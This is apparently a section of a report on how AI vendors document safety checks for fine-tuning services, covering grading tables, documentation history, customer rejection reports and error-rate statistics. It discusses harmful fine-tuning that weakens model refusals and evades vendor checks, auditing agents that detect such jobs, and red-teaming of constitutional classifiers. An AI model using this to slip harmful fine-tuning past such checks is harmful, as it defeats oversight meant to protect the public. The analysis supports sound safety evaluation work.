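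Microsoft also runs fine-tuning for models it didn't make, but it publishes its own harm categories, the stages at which it runs checks, and sample messages for each stage.

### Grades

This report grades Anthropic and Amazon separately because a customer who read only one company's documents would get a very different picture. The grades cover the Claude fine-tuning service as the companies documented it, including pages that stayed online after the service stopped accepting new jobs.

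| Item | Anthropic | AWS | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and training methods | Not stated | Described | The error concerns Anthropic's models, and AWS lists only one as tunable |
| Stage | Not stated | Mentioned | AWS links the tests to a fine-tuning job but doesn't say when they run |
| Harm categories | Not stated | Mentioned | AWS points to Anthropic's usage policies; Anthropic doesn't connect them to any test of training data |
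| Unit judged | Not stated | Mentioned | The tests flag a job because of its "materials" |
| Detection method | Not stated | Mentioned | "Automated tests" |
| Threshold per example | Not stated | Not stated | Neither company discloses that one exists |
| Failures tolerated | Not stated | Not stated | One bad example might be enough, or many |
| What the customer is told | Not stated | Specified | AWS publishes the text of the message |
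| Appeal or exemption | Mentioned | Mentioned | A general dispute process at Anthropic; "contact support" at AWS |
| Data retention and human review | Described | Described | Anthropic explains its access and the exception for Covered Models; AWS's statements on human review differ between pages |
| Error rates | Not stated | Not stated | No figures for false positives or false negatives |
| Notice of changes | Mentioned | Mentioned | Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of most new contract terms, and AWS dates changes in availability; neither covers the tests |

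Anthropic's safety claim doesn't raise any of its grades because the claim is about the result of fine-tuning, and the checklist is about how a vendor checks data and models. The claim would have counted if Anthropic had named a test that supports it.

AWS's only top grade is for documenting the message customers get if the tests flag their job. The message contains very little information, but customers could at least know that in advance.

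## How the documentation changed between 2023 and 2026

Vendors usually overwrite the old wording when they update their documentation. A customer whose training file starts to fail may want to know whether and when the vendor changed its published rules. The surviving evidence can often place a change between two dates, but rarely on a particular day.

### How to date a change

An archived copy of a web page shows that the wording existed by the date of the copy, but the vendor may have written it much earlier. For example, an unofficial copy of OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, saved in September 2025, gives a price that applies "after the free period ends on October 31, 2024" and covers training on images, which OpenAI introduced on October 1, 2024. OpenAI therefore probably wrote this version in October 2024, eleven months before the date of the copy. This version lacks the list of 13 safety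 categories that OpenAI later added. A reader who relied on the date of the copy would conclude that OpenAI added the list after September 2025, but it could have done so almost a year earlier.

New text can also appear on an old page. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) is dated August 20, 2024, but opens with a notice from May 2026 about the end of the service. Microsoft's post announcing fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo must date from October 2023, because it describes a conference on November 14, 2023 as "next month". It now sits under a menu of "Microsoft Foundry" products, a name Microsoft adopted much later.

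Public documentation repositories are better evidence because they record the date and wording of each edit. Microsoft keeps the source of many documentation pages in GitHub repositories. Its safety evaluation page has an "Edit" link, which normally leads to such a repository.

Release notes give exact dates, but only for changes the vendor chooses to announce. OpenAI's *Changelog* has entries about fine-tuning on eleven days between October 2023 and June 2025, including one for a new metadata field, but none mentions a data check or a model check. A later copy of the *Changelog*, which runs to November 24, 2026, has an entry on IPv6 support but none on either check from June 2026 onwards.

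OpenAI also revises old entries. In the entry for August 7, 2026, a model's name changed from `daybreak-red-latest` in the earlier copy to `gpt-daybreak-red-latest` in the later one. Links in old entries lead to current guides, so a customer who follows a link in a 2024 announcement won't see what the guide contained at the time.

Contract terms are often easier to compare than guides because their clauses keep the same headings from one version to the next. A dated forum post in which a customer quotes an error message shows that the vendor was already using that message, even if no official page mentioned it yet.

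### OpenAI moves from data to models

OpenAI published its first and fullest account of how it screens text for supervised fine-tuning in August 2023. *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* stated that OpenAI screened training data with "our Moderation API and a GPT-4 powered moderation system" to detect data that conflicted with its safety standards and so preserve the original model's safety features. The announcement didn't mention any test of the fine-tuned model.

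Customers could learn from the 2023 statement that the data check used two systems, one of which developers could run themselves. The statement didn't give the threshold or explain what happened if the two systems disagreed, but it would still have earned a grade of *described* for the detection method. OpenAI's current guides earn only *mentioned*, because they refer to "automated screening" without naming a system. The 2023 statement can't raise that grade, because it was about GPT-3.5 Turbo and OpenAI's later guides don't confirm that it still applies.

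The phrase "our Moderation API" in that statement has since changed its meaning. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a classifier based on GPT-4o. It covered more kinds of harm than the previous one and was more accurate, especially in languages other than English. The announcement was about the public API, so customers couldn't tell whether the data check had also switched to the new classifier. If it had, a training file in Korean might have received a different result in October than in August, even though "our Moderation API" would still have described the method correctly.

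In June 2026, OpenAI published this classifier's accuracy figures for each category in *Omni-moderation information for developers*. By then, its fine-tuning guides no longer named the classifier as part of the data check, so the figures are a useful guide to that check only if the 2023 description still holds.

OpenAI's August 2024 announcement of GPT-4o fine-tuning shifted the emphasis from training data to fine-tuned models. It referred to "layered safety mitigations" and gave two examples, automated safety tests of the models and monitoring of their use, but didn't mention screening the training data. Six weeks later, *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* repeated the two examples in almost the same words. Neither announcement named a category of harm or explained what would happen to a model that failed the tests.

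In both announcements, OpenAI said that it ran the tests "continuously", which suggests that it might test a model again after the customer had started using it. The current guide describes an assessment after the job is complete but doesn't mention whether OpenAI repeats it. A customer whose model passed in 2025 therefore can't tell from the guide whether a stricter test could block the same model later.

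OpenAI added the list of 13 categories next, at some point between October 2024 and June 2026. The list isn't in the October 2024 guide, where OpenAI wrote that a model "should be available right away" once its job is complete. By June 2026, OpenAI had published the list, the rule about pass thresholds and the instructions for finding out which categories failed. The change is hard to date more precisely. The later guide covers GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025, but OpenAI could have written the safety text earlier and updated the guide's models afterward. The link to the May 2024 version of the Model Spec is only weak evidence of an early date, because people often copy old links into new pages.

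In OpenAI's announcements, the description of the data check shrank as the description of the model check grew. OpenAI wrote only about data in 2023, and only about models and their use in 2024. The guides followed this pattern less closely. The October 2024 guide already didn't mention screening text before the 13 categories appeared, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have replaced one description with the other in a single edit. The same guide also had a detailed rule about images, with the four exclusions that still apply. OpenAI later described when it screens data for reinforcement fine-tuning, a method it released in May 2025. The account of the data check became less detailed only for text in supervised fine-tuning, but that is the default method and probably the one most customers used.

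There was good reason to say more about testing models, because Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that harmless-looking data could weaken a model's refusals, which no inspection of the file would reveal. But this didn't justify saying less about the data, because OpenAI kept rejecting files. In August 2025, a customer whose file OpenAI had rejected as unsafe asked in the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* whether the fine-tuning check was stricter than the public API. In 2023, OpenAI had at least told customers that a second system was involved.

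Between June and November 2026, OpenAI removed the statement that it ran safety checks on "all fine-tuned models", which was its clearest deletion. The deletion doesn't show that OpenAI stopped checking any models. OpenAI can also change its checks without changing the documentation, and one customer suspected that it had. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* reported that a dataset that had once produced an acceptable model no longer did.

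### Microsoft's safety page falls behind

Microsoft began offering GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning as a public preview in October 2023, two months after OpenAI. The post announcing it opens with responsible AI and promotes Azure AI Content Safety, a tool for filtering harmful text, but the passage on fine-tuning doesn't mention checking the training data or the resulting model. OpenAI had said in its own announcement that it screened training data for this model, but Microsoft gave customers no comparable statement.

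By autumn 2024, Microsoft had made fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini generally available. In *Announcing fine-tuning for customization and support for new models in Azure AI* (2024), Microsoft promised "built in safety guardrails for fine-tuned models" without explaining what they were. The data check was running by October 14, when Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, quoted the error message for a GPT-4o job that had failed because of violent content.

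The first two sentences of Cohen's message match the sample on Microsoft's safety page, except for the types of harm. Cohen's message then has a heading for the harmful lines of each type, which the sample omits. So in October 2024 Microsoft was already using a more helpful message than the one in the copy of the safety page saved in 2025. Either Microsoft wrote the sample before it added line numbers to the message and never updated the sample, or it left them out to keep the sample short.

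The date of the safety page's first version is less certain. A stored copy has two recorded storage dates, March and November 2025. In it, Microsoft describes GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 as its most advanced models for fine-tuning. That would have been true only between GPT-4o becoming available for fine-tuning in 2024 and GPT-4.1 doing so, so the wording probably dates from late 2024 or the first half of 2025, whichever storage date is right.

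Microsoft does not appear to have ever been more precise about its limits. Its announcement of GPT-4 fine-tuning gave no severity level either. The page about the safety check still had "(preview)" in its title when customers could already deploy a fine-tuned GPT-4o as a finished product.

As the range of models available for fine-tuning changed, the safety page became a worse guide to which ones Microsoft checks, even if the page's text stayed the same. In October 2024, the available models included two older text models and three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, none of which the page names. By February 2025, Microsoft listed six models: the three GPT-3.5 Turbo versions, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The page named three of them. It named two of the eleven models that customers could fine-tune in May 2026.

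The older guide also helps explain why Microsoft's transparency note still says fine-tuning isn't available for vision models. In October 2024, the general guide said Azure OpenAI supported only "text-to-text fine-tuning". The note's statement was probably correct when Microsoft wrote it, but Microsoft didn't revise it after adding image support. The note's other statements about fine-tuning may be equally old, including the one implying that the safety checks cover every advanced model.

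### Google, Anthropic and AWS

Google changed the models customers could tune and the tools for tuning them, but its documentation still didn't mention safety checks. In 2023, customers could tune PaLM 2, the predecessor of Gemini. Google then moved tuning to Gemini, both on Google Cloud and in the Gemini API, a separate service for developers. Tuning in the Gemini API ended in May 2025, when Google retired the last model that supported it there, but it remained available on Google Cloud.

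A Google Cloud guide archived in September 2024 covers a single model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. It explains how to start, list and cancel tuning jobs and how to send the tuned model a question. The measurements it describes are technical, such as how often the model correctly predicts the next word fragment. The steps after tuning are much the same in the July 2026 guide, though by then Google had added separate checkpoints and the optional evaluation that customers design themselves. These additions gave customers more ways to measure a model's performance, but neither version describes a data check or a test that a model must pass.

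Google's general advice on safety has a similar gap. In August 2025, Google Cloud warned that inaccurate or biased data could make a model perform worse, and suggested tuning on specialist data to make up for a model's limited expertise. It didn't warn that tuning itself can weaken refusals. A hospital that followed this advice would have known to look for medical errors, but would have had no particular reason to test whether the tuned model had become more willing to help with a crime.

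Anthropic's contract terms changed more clearly. An undated archived version of the service terms lists only Amazon's and Google's clouds as places to use Claude. It probably predates Microsoft's sale of access to Claude, which had begun by June 2026. In that version, Anthropic says without exception that it has no technical access to customers' data on those clouds. By November 2026, the terms had an exception that lets Anthropic keep and review data from "Covered Models" for safety. The newer terms give customers less privacy but are more specific about when Anthropic may look at their data.

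The clause on fine-tuning hardly changed, if at all, and neither version mentions screening the customer's data. The clause remained in the contract after AWS ended its service for fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku, so it isn't evidence that customers can still fine-tune a Claude model.

AWS's error message about "automated tests" on Claude fine-tuning jobs is hard to date. It is unlikely to be older than July 2024, when the preview opened and customers could first start such jobs themselves. AWS's November 2024 launch post doesn't mention the tests, but launch posts seldom discuss errors, so the omission is weak evidence that the message came later.

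### OpenAI closes its service while Microsoft extends training

OpenAI was much more exact about closing its fine-tuning service than about checking the models. On its page of upcoming retirements, OpenAI sets out three steps:

| Date | Who can no longer create fine-tuning jobs |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
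| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers of the self-serve platform |

The *Changelog* doesn't record the first step. Its two entries for May 7, 2026 are about voice models and a plugin for OpenAI's coding tool. Customers were told by email, and one of them quotes the message in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. According to the email, active customers can run training jobs "through" January 6, but according to the retirement page, they can no longer create jobs "on this date". A customer planning one last job would be safer starting it by January 5.

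That job might not be worth the money, because a customer who trains GPT-4.1 on January 5, 2027 will be able to use the result for only nine days. OpenAI said in May that fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired the base models, but it didn't announce the January 14 retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until October 14. That three months' notice also seems too short, since OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. Customers can see this because OpenAI publishes both the promise and the date of each notice. It doesn't keep a comparable record for its data check or model check.

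Microsoft, by contrast, kept fine-tuning available for some of the same models. In February 2026, davevoutila announced that Microsoft was extending training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers and giving new ones until March 31 to join them. The announcement promoted Microsoft as the only company that would offer fine-tuning of these two models from April. Customers can use their fine-tuned models until March 31, 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's versions stop working. For GPT-4.1, Microsoft plans to allow training until it retires the base model and to keep customers' versions running for another year.

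The post gives the end of GPT-4o training as "no earlier than" September 31, 2026, a date that doesn't exist, so Microsoft presumably meant September 30. The phrase gives only the earliest possible end date, so a customer reading the post in December 2026 couldn't tell whether training was still open.

Until January, existing customers can use OpenAI's fine-tuning guides to prepare a file or to understand why a model failed. After that, there will be no new fine-tuning jobs, and the guides will mainly be useful as a record, for example to somebody investigating how a customer's model passed OpenAI's tests or to another vendor writing its own guide. Saving dated copies would help anyone who expects to need them.

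Parts of the guides are out of date. The supervised guide recommends testing a fine-tuned model with OpenAI's evaluation platform, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026. Customers who follow the guide's advice to run their own safety tests will need a different tool.

A customer who moves to Azure can fine-tune GPT-4.1 there, but OpenAI's documentation won't help much because Microsoft runs its own checks. Microsoft's safety page matters more as OpenAI's service closes, but the stored version doesn't mention GPT-4.1.

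### The changes in order

The last column covers only how much the text discloses about checks and the handling of customers' data. A change can make the text more specific even if customers dislike the rule.

| Date | Change | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OpenAI names two systems that screen training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | More specific |
| October 2023 | Microsoft announces GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning without describing any checks | Neither |
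| July 2024 or later | AWS documents an error message about automated tests on Claude jobs | More specific |
| August 2024 | OpenAI mentions safety tests of fine-tuned models, but no longer mentions screening data | More specific about models, less specific about data |
| By October 2024 | OpenAI lists the kinds of image it excludes from training | More specific |
| Autumn 2024 | Microsoft promises "safety guardrails" for fine-tuned models | Neither |
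| Probably late 2024 or early 2025 | Microsoft publishes a page on its data check and model check, with sample messages | More specific |
| Between October 2024 and June 2026 | OpenAI publishes 13 categories and a rule for blocking models | More specific |
| Between September 2024 and July 2026 | Google adds checkpoints and an optional evaluation to its tuning guide | Neither |
| May 2025 or later | OpenAI describes when it screens data for reinforcement fine-tuning | More specific |
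| Between February 2025 and May 2026 | Microsoft adds models that its safety page doesn't name | Less specific |
| February 2026 | Microsoft extends GPT-4o training for existing customers | Neither |
| From May 2026 | OpenAI announces the end of self-serve fine-tuning | Neither |
| Between June and November 2026 | OpenAI removes its statement about safety checks on "all fine-tuned models" | Less specific |
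| By November 2026 | Anthropic adds an exception that lets it review data from Covered Models | More specific |

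## What rejected jobs reveal about unstated rules and error rates

Customers have sometimes learned about a rule only when a job failed. The error messages, job logs and a few staff replies in their forum posts reveal several rules that OpenAI and Microsoft leave out of their guides. The posts can't show how often the checks make mistakes, and no vendor has published an error rate for its data check or its model check.

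### What OpenAI's rejection message implies

OpenAI gives two possible reasons when it rejects a training file as unsafe. According to the message quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, the file either "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or "attempts to create model outputs" that violate them.

"Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some bad examples, though its guides don't mention this. The phrase about model outputs suggests that OpenAI can also reject a file for what the examples would teach the model, even if each one looks acceptable. OpenAI sends the same message in both cases, although a few stray examples are a much smaller problem for a customer than a project OpenAI objects to as a whole.

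OpenAI used to tell customers more about problems in their training files. In December 2023, a customer working in healthcare wrote in *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization* that OpenAI had flagged multiple lines of a training file, and the customer knew which ones. In a 2024 thread, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, customers complained that OpenAI no longer identified the lines. One asked how anyone with 1,000 examples would know what to change.

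At least some of the vagueness was deliberate, according to a reply in the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*. In late 2024, wguo6358 complained there that OpenAI kept rejecting pictures of industrial settings. The person who replied, evidently an OpenAI employee since they could look up the customer's file, said OpenAI had kept its messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse" and was making them more specific. Naming the faulty images might have helped somebody disguise a harmful file, but it would also have helped wguo6358, who eventually realised that some of the pictures accidentally included human faces, which OpenAI excludes.

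The same employee said OpenAI could allow customers at "a high enough trust tier" to train on images of people, an exemption the vision guide doesn't mention. Later in the thread, the employee explained that OpenAI reviews what these customers want to do, and that they can't get the status just by paying. A company with a good reason to train on faces wouldn't have known from the guide that it could ask for an exemption.

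OpenAI and Microsoft also check validation files, the separate examples that customers can supply to measure a model's performance. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer reports that OpenAI sometimes blamed the validation file in its message. The message Ayala received from Microsoft begins "Validation file". The model doesn't learn from these examples, so customers could reasonably have assumed that the checks didn't cover them. Microsoft's safety page refers only to training data.

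### Files that the public classifier passed

Customers have reported since 2023 that screening a file with OpenAI's free Moderation API before uploading it doesn't predict the result of the data check. OpenAI's support team recommended the API to an academic in the 2024 thread who was training a model to classify political discourse. The healthcare customer ran the lines OpenAI had flagged through the API, which flagged none of them. Another customer removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the API had flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the file. A third customer's job failed even though no example scored above 0.12 in any category, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer removed every example the API flagged in any category, which left only 6% of the file, and OpenAI rejected that too.

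Conversely, one customer reported that OpenAI had trained a model on some examples that the Moderation API flagged. OpenAI may have tolerated them because there were so few, or its data check may use a different classifier. In 2023, OpenAI disclosed a second system, based on GPT-4.

Some of these accounts are weaker than they sound. Cohen used OpenAI's API to screen a file for Azure and posted the script. The script sets a very strict threshold of 0.001 but never applies it, so it removed only the examples that the API flagged at its ordinary settings. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* also reports using a threshold of 0.001 but doesn't show the code. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the customer first writes that the API flagged none of the examples and later that it flagged "hardly anything".

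The posted scripts also score different units of text. Cohen scored each message separately, while the customer in the other thread joined all the messages in an example and scored them together. Neither could tell whether the vendor did the same.

OpenAI also rejected the academic's second attempt, which used a public dataset of tweets that is a standard test for detecting a writer's position on an issue. This rejection is better evidence because other researchers can judge the tweets themselves, whereas they have to take most customers' word that a file is harmless. The academic described the data as mostly short political statements, with some offensive language. A customer reported that OpenAI also rejected a file of election campaign emails, but that rejection may have been correct, since OpenAI's usage policies restrict political campaigning.

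Several customers found that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for a newer model. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* could still train GPT-3.5 on a file that failed for GPT-4.1 mini and every version of GPT-4o. The data check therefore seems stricter for some models than for others, and OpenAI's guides don't mention this either.

### The same data with different results

A second customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* complained that OpenAI could accept a dataset and then block it a month later. The customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* started two jobs at the same time that used the same training and validation data and differed only in a formatting detail. One job finished, and OpenAI blocked the other.

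The model check can also change its result. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reran an old GPT-4.1 mini job with the same data, random seed and settings, and the new model failed although the earlier one had passed. Because the seed was the same, chance variation in training is a less likely explanation. According to a reply, OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again", and the customer might need to wait a day or two before retrying. This suggests that the fault was OpenAI's, but it is unclear from the reply whether it lay in a threshold, the test prompts or the software.

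*Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* contains an almost identical reply, in a case where the model check had crashed before reaching a verdict. A customer asked for a release note or change log, and the person who had posted the reply said they had "no further information to share". Another customer then reported that the errors were continuing. The crashed test and the changed verdict may have had the same cause, since both received almost the same answer.

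The error message in that thread gives the name of the test that crashed, `refusals_v3`, and the category tested, hate. Other customers saw the same error for illicit and sexual content. The name suggests that OpenAI measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests in each category, and that this is at least the third version of the test. OpenAI's guide gives neither the name nor the version, so a customer whose model passed an earlier version had no way to know the test had changed.

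*Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* includes a job log from February 2026 in which the test ended in an internal error on all three attempts, and the service then marked the job "failed". Other customers had the same problem with unrelated datasets, and for one it had started within the previous 24 hours. This was almost certainly a malfunction, so anyone counting failed jobs to measure how strict OpenAI is would have to leave such cases out.

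A real verdict against a model may also be correct even if the training data looked harmless. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked*, a customer had trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers without trouble, then used them as the preferred answers in preference fine-tuning. The files passed the data check, but OpenAI blocked the finished model. The customer couldn't understand why, since the data seemed fine. But fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals, so the model check may have worked correctly.

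The same applies to thomas11, who wrote in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* about spending $500 to train a model to write a specialised programming language. OpenAI said it had found harassment, and thomas11 replied that the training material didn't contain a single negative word. That would rebut a finding from a check of the data, but not one from a test of the model's answers. According to thomas11, OpenAI's support chatbot said there had been no charge because the job failed. Microsoft puts its equivalent rule on its safety page.

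### What Microsoft's messages add

The 70 beside "violence" in Ayala's message is probably the number of lines that failed, so Microsoft seems to judge examples individually. The number of failures Microsoft tolerates isn't clear from the message, because a file with 70 violent lines would fail whether the limit was zero or 50.

Neither Ayala's post nor Cohen's shows any line numbers under the heading for harmful lines. Ayala or the forum software may have removed them. Cohen complained that Microsoft's interface didn't identify the bad rows. Cohen's file included scenes from films and television, so Microsoft may have been right about the violence.

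Microsoft's image check also changed without an explanation. Lin (2025), in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, reported in March 2025 that Microsoft was flagging most of a file's images as CAPTCHAs. Files it had accepted a month earlier now failed the same way. A forum moderator working for Microsoft replied that OpenAI had "likely updated" its policies and told Lin to check OpenAI's documentation. Microsoft runs this service itself, so its representative was guessing about the company's own rule. The guess may still have been right, since the fine-tuning index of OpenAI's forum lists a thread from the following month about images detected as CAPTCHAs, which would fit a shared image classifier.

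### Why complaints can't give an error rate

One rejected file can be enough to show that a rule exists. Measuring how often the rule rejects acceptable files also requires knowing how many acceptable files passed, and customers have little reason to post about those. OpenAI's forum index shows 30 fine-tuning threads, at least seven of them about safety checks. The threads indicate what customers want help with, but seven threads could come from 100 wrong rejections or 10,000.

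Some complaints are also duplicates. The one about the 17 examples out of 900 appears in two threads in the same words, so a careless reader would count it twice.

Customers can misjudge which rejections are mistakes. wguo6358 estimated a false-positive rate of almost 80% before noticing the faces. Another customer in that thread put the rate at about 100 images in 22,000, or 0.5%, which is the closest any of these posts comes to a measurement. That figure is uncertain because OpenAI's message at the time didn't distinguish between a forbidden image and one that the service couldn't download.

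Complaints reveal even less about false negatives. A customer whose harmful file passed has no reason to report it.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its moderation makes mistakes, without giving numbers. The employee in the image thread wrote, "I wish we had better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not". OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe*, a help article about the company's web page for trying out models, explains that its moderation systems err towards flagging too much rather than missing something harmful. If OpenAI tunes its fine-tuning checks the same way, customers should expect some false positives, but they can't tell whether that means one file in 1,000 or one in ten.

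### Why the number of tolerated failures matters

Even a published error rate for individual examples wouldn't tell customers how often a vendor wrongly rejects whole files. Let *p* be the chance that the data check flags an acceptable example, *n* the number of examples in the file, and *k* the number of flags the vendor tolerates. If the errors are independent, the chance that the vendor rejects a completely acceptable file is

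1 − Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* examples from *n*. If the vendor tolerates no flags, this reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses a false-positive rate of 0.5% per example and gives the share of acceptable files that would fail.

| Rule | 50 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on any flag | 22% | 99.3% | Almost all |
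| Reject above 10 flags | Almost none | 1.35% | Almost all |
| Reject if more than 1% of examples have flags | 22% | 1.35% | Almost none |

When files contain 1,000 examples, the same classifier either blocks nearly every acceptable file or lets nearly all of them through, depending on whether the vendor tolerates ten flags per file. A fixed limit on flags penalises customers with large files, while a percentage limit penalises those with small ones. OpenAI's phrase "too many examples" could describe either kind of limit.

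Microsoft's documentation says that harmful content above a severity level makes the job fail, which seems to match the first row, where one flagged example is enough to reject a file. If Microsoft wanted to reject no more than 1% of acceptable files with 1,000 examples, its data check could then wrongly flag only about one example in 100,000. That would be remarkably accurate, so it seems more likely that Microsoft tolerates some flags or sets the severity level high enough that most borderline text passes.

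The assumption of independence is unrealistic for many training files, because one customer's examples tend to resemble each other. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the examples from 2.5% of customers, such as those who work with political tweets, and none of anybody else's. If all the files are the same size, the overall false-positive rate is still 0.5% per example. But a customer with 1,000 political tweets can expect about 200 false flags, so the vendor will reject the file under every rule in the table. Raising the limit from zero to ten flags makes no difference, because the same 2.5% of customers fail either way.

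The run-time safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 show how an average can hide a problem in one field. These safeguards hand some requests to a less capable model. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a later update cut the number of biology requests handed over by about 85% and substantially reduced false positives.

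### Many categories and few harmful jobs

A model check with several categories has more chances to make a mistake. OpenAI tests a model in 13 categories and blocks it if it fails any one. If an acceptable model has a 1% chance of failing each category by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that OpenAI blocks it is

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12.2%

If each of OpenAI's 13 categories had a false-positive rate of 1%, about one acceptable model in eight would fail the whole check, assuming errors in different categories were independent. The share could range from 1%, if the same models failed every category, to 13%, if no model failed more than one. Errors probably overlap to some extent, since a model's blunt style might lead a grader to mark it down for both hate and threats. Vendors should therefore publish the false-positive rate for the whole check, because customers can't calculate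 it from the rates for each category.

The share of rejections that are correct also depends on how many harmful jobs customers submit. Suppose 1% of jobs are harmful, and a vendor's checks detect 90% of those and wrongly reject 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 jobs:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jobs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable jobs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All jobs | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

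Only 90 of the 288 rejections are correct, or about 31%. In general, if *h* is the share of jobs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of correct rejections is

*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

The same checks would be right in 83% of rejections if 10% of jobs were harmful, but in only about 4% if 0.1% were. This calculation uses averages over all jobs, so it doesn't assume that errors are independent.

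A vendor's checks can approve 98% of acceptable jobs and still lead to a forum full of justified complaints. Customers can't calculate the false-positive rate from those complaints without knowing how many jobs the vendor handled and how many were harmful, and vendors publish neither number.

### Error rates for related classifiers

AI companies do publish performance figures for similar systems. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each of the Moderation API's 13 categories. This score summarises the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On text, the classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI ran these tests when it released the classifier in September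 2024.

A customer can't convert these scores into a false-positive rate. The scores cover every possible threshold, while the API flags text at only one, and they depend on how common harmful text was in the test data. A classifier that detects 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones has a precision of 98% if half the texts are harmful, but only 31% if one in 100 is. The scores also describe the public API, and customers have repeatedly found that its results differ from the data check's.

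Anthropic's figures are easier to use. Its constitutional classifiers are run-time filters meant to stop people from getting dangerous information out of Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the first generation refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased compute use by 23%, while the new system refuses 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the new system, no attack got answers to all eight of the test's target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's extra compute at about 1%. The system screens all traffic with a test of the model's internal activity that takes little compute, and a stronger classifier examines only the suspicious exchanges.

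The 0.05% includes requests that the system was right to refuse, so it isn't a false-positive rate. But even if every refusal was a mistake, the system wrongly refused at most one request in 2,000. A fine-tuning vendor could publish the same kind of figure without reviewing any files. If it rejected 0.8% of all training files last year, then it wrongly rejected at most 0.8% of those files.

Even at Anthropic's improved rate, a data check that tolerated no flags would reject many acceptable files. If a classifier had an independent 0.05% chance of wrongly flagging each example, 39% of acceptable files with 1,000 examples would fail. At a 0.38% chance, about 98% would fail. Training files differ from ordinary traffic, so these figures only illustrate how strict such a rule is.

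Research on detecting harmful fine-tuning is closer to what vendors' checks are meant to do. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 as an auditor, giving it the training file and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor could read training examples, question both models, run a test with 330 harmful prompts and write code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The test set had eight harmful models and five benign ones, all fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and the auditor examined each model 20 times.

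The auditor detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a 1% false-positive rate when it had all its tools. It detected 23.1% when it only read the training data and 19.4% when it only ran the harmful prompts. These figures suggest that a vendor can detect many more harmful jobs by examining the data and the model together, though some combinations of tools did worse than simpler ones.

The 1% false-alarm rate is imprecise because it represents a single false alarm in 100 audits of benign models. A threshold strict enough to avoid that alarm reduced the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. Even if the audits had been independent, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as about 4.7%, at 95% confidence. They weren't independent because they covered only five models, which also can't represent all the ordinary things customers do.

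Egler and colleagues chose harmful jobs that had passed OpenAI's checks. Their results show how well the auditor handles difficult cases, but don't give a false-negative rate for OpenAI, because it may catch most of the easier ones. The auditor also wouldn't be reliable enough to block jobs by itself. If 1% of jobs were harmful and the measured rates held, only about 36% of its rejections would be correct.

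The study also shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a false positive. One benign model, trained on text in Kashmiri, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Another was trained on educational examples of insecure code. Egler and colleagues counted high scores for these models as errors, but accepted that the auditor's reasons were sometimes justified. A vendor would have to make the same decision before publishing a false positive rate. Errors in a data check can be judged by whether the vendor permits the file's contents, but errors in a model check have to be judged by the model's behaviour, however harmless the file was.

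### A statement of error rates

A vendor can give customers a useful upper limit on its false-positive rate by testing a few hundred acceptable jobs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent acceptable jobs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 jobs, so a vendor that tests about 300 and rejects none can state with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%. With 30 jobs and no errors, it could only claim a rate below about 10%. With one error, it would need roughly 475 jobs to support the 1% claim.

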